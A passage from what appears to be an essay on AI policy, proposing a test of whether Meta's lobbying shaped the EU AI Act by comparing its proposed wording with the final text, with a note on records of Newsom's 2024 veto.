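- **The veto:** the advice that Newsom's staff gave him in September 2024, along with his office's correspondence with companies and investors.

Researchers could already test whether Meta's lobbying changed the EU's AI Act. During the trilogues, Meta sent national governments a 134-page document that set out the positions of the Commission, Parliament and Council in three columns and its own proposed wording in a fourth. Corporate Europe Observatory has published the lobbying papers it obtained from the Swedish government. The test would compare every change Meta wanted with the final Act, leaving out those that an EU institution or the US government had also proposed. A few matches could be coincidence,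 but many would be hard to explain without Meta's lobbying.
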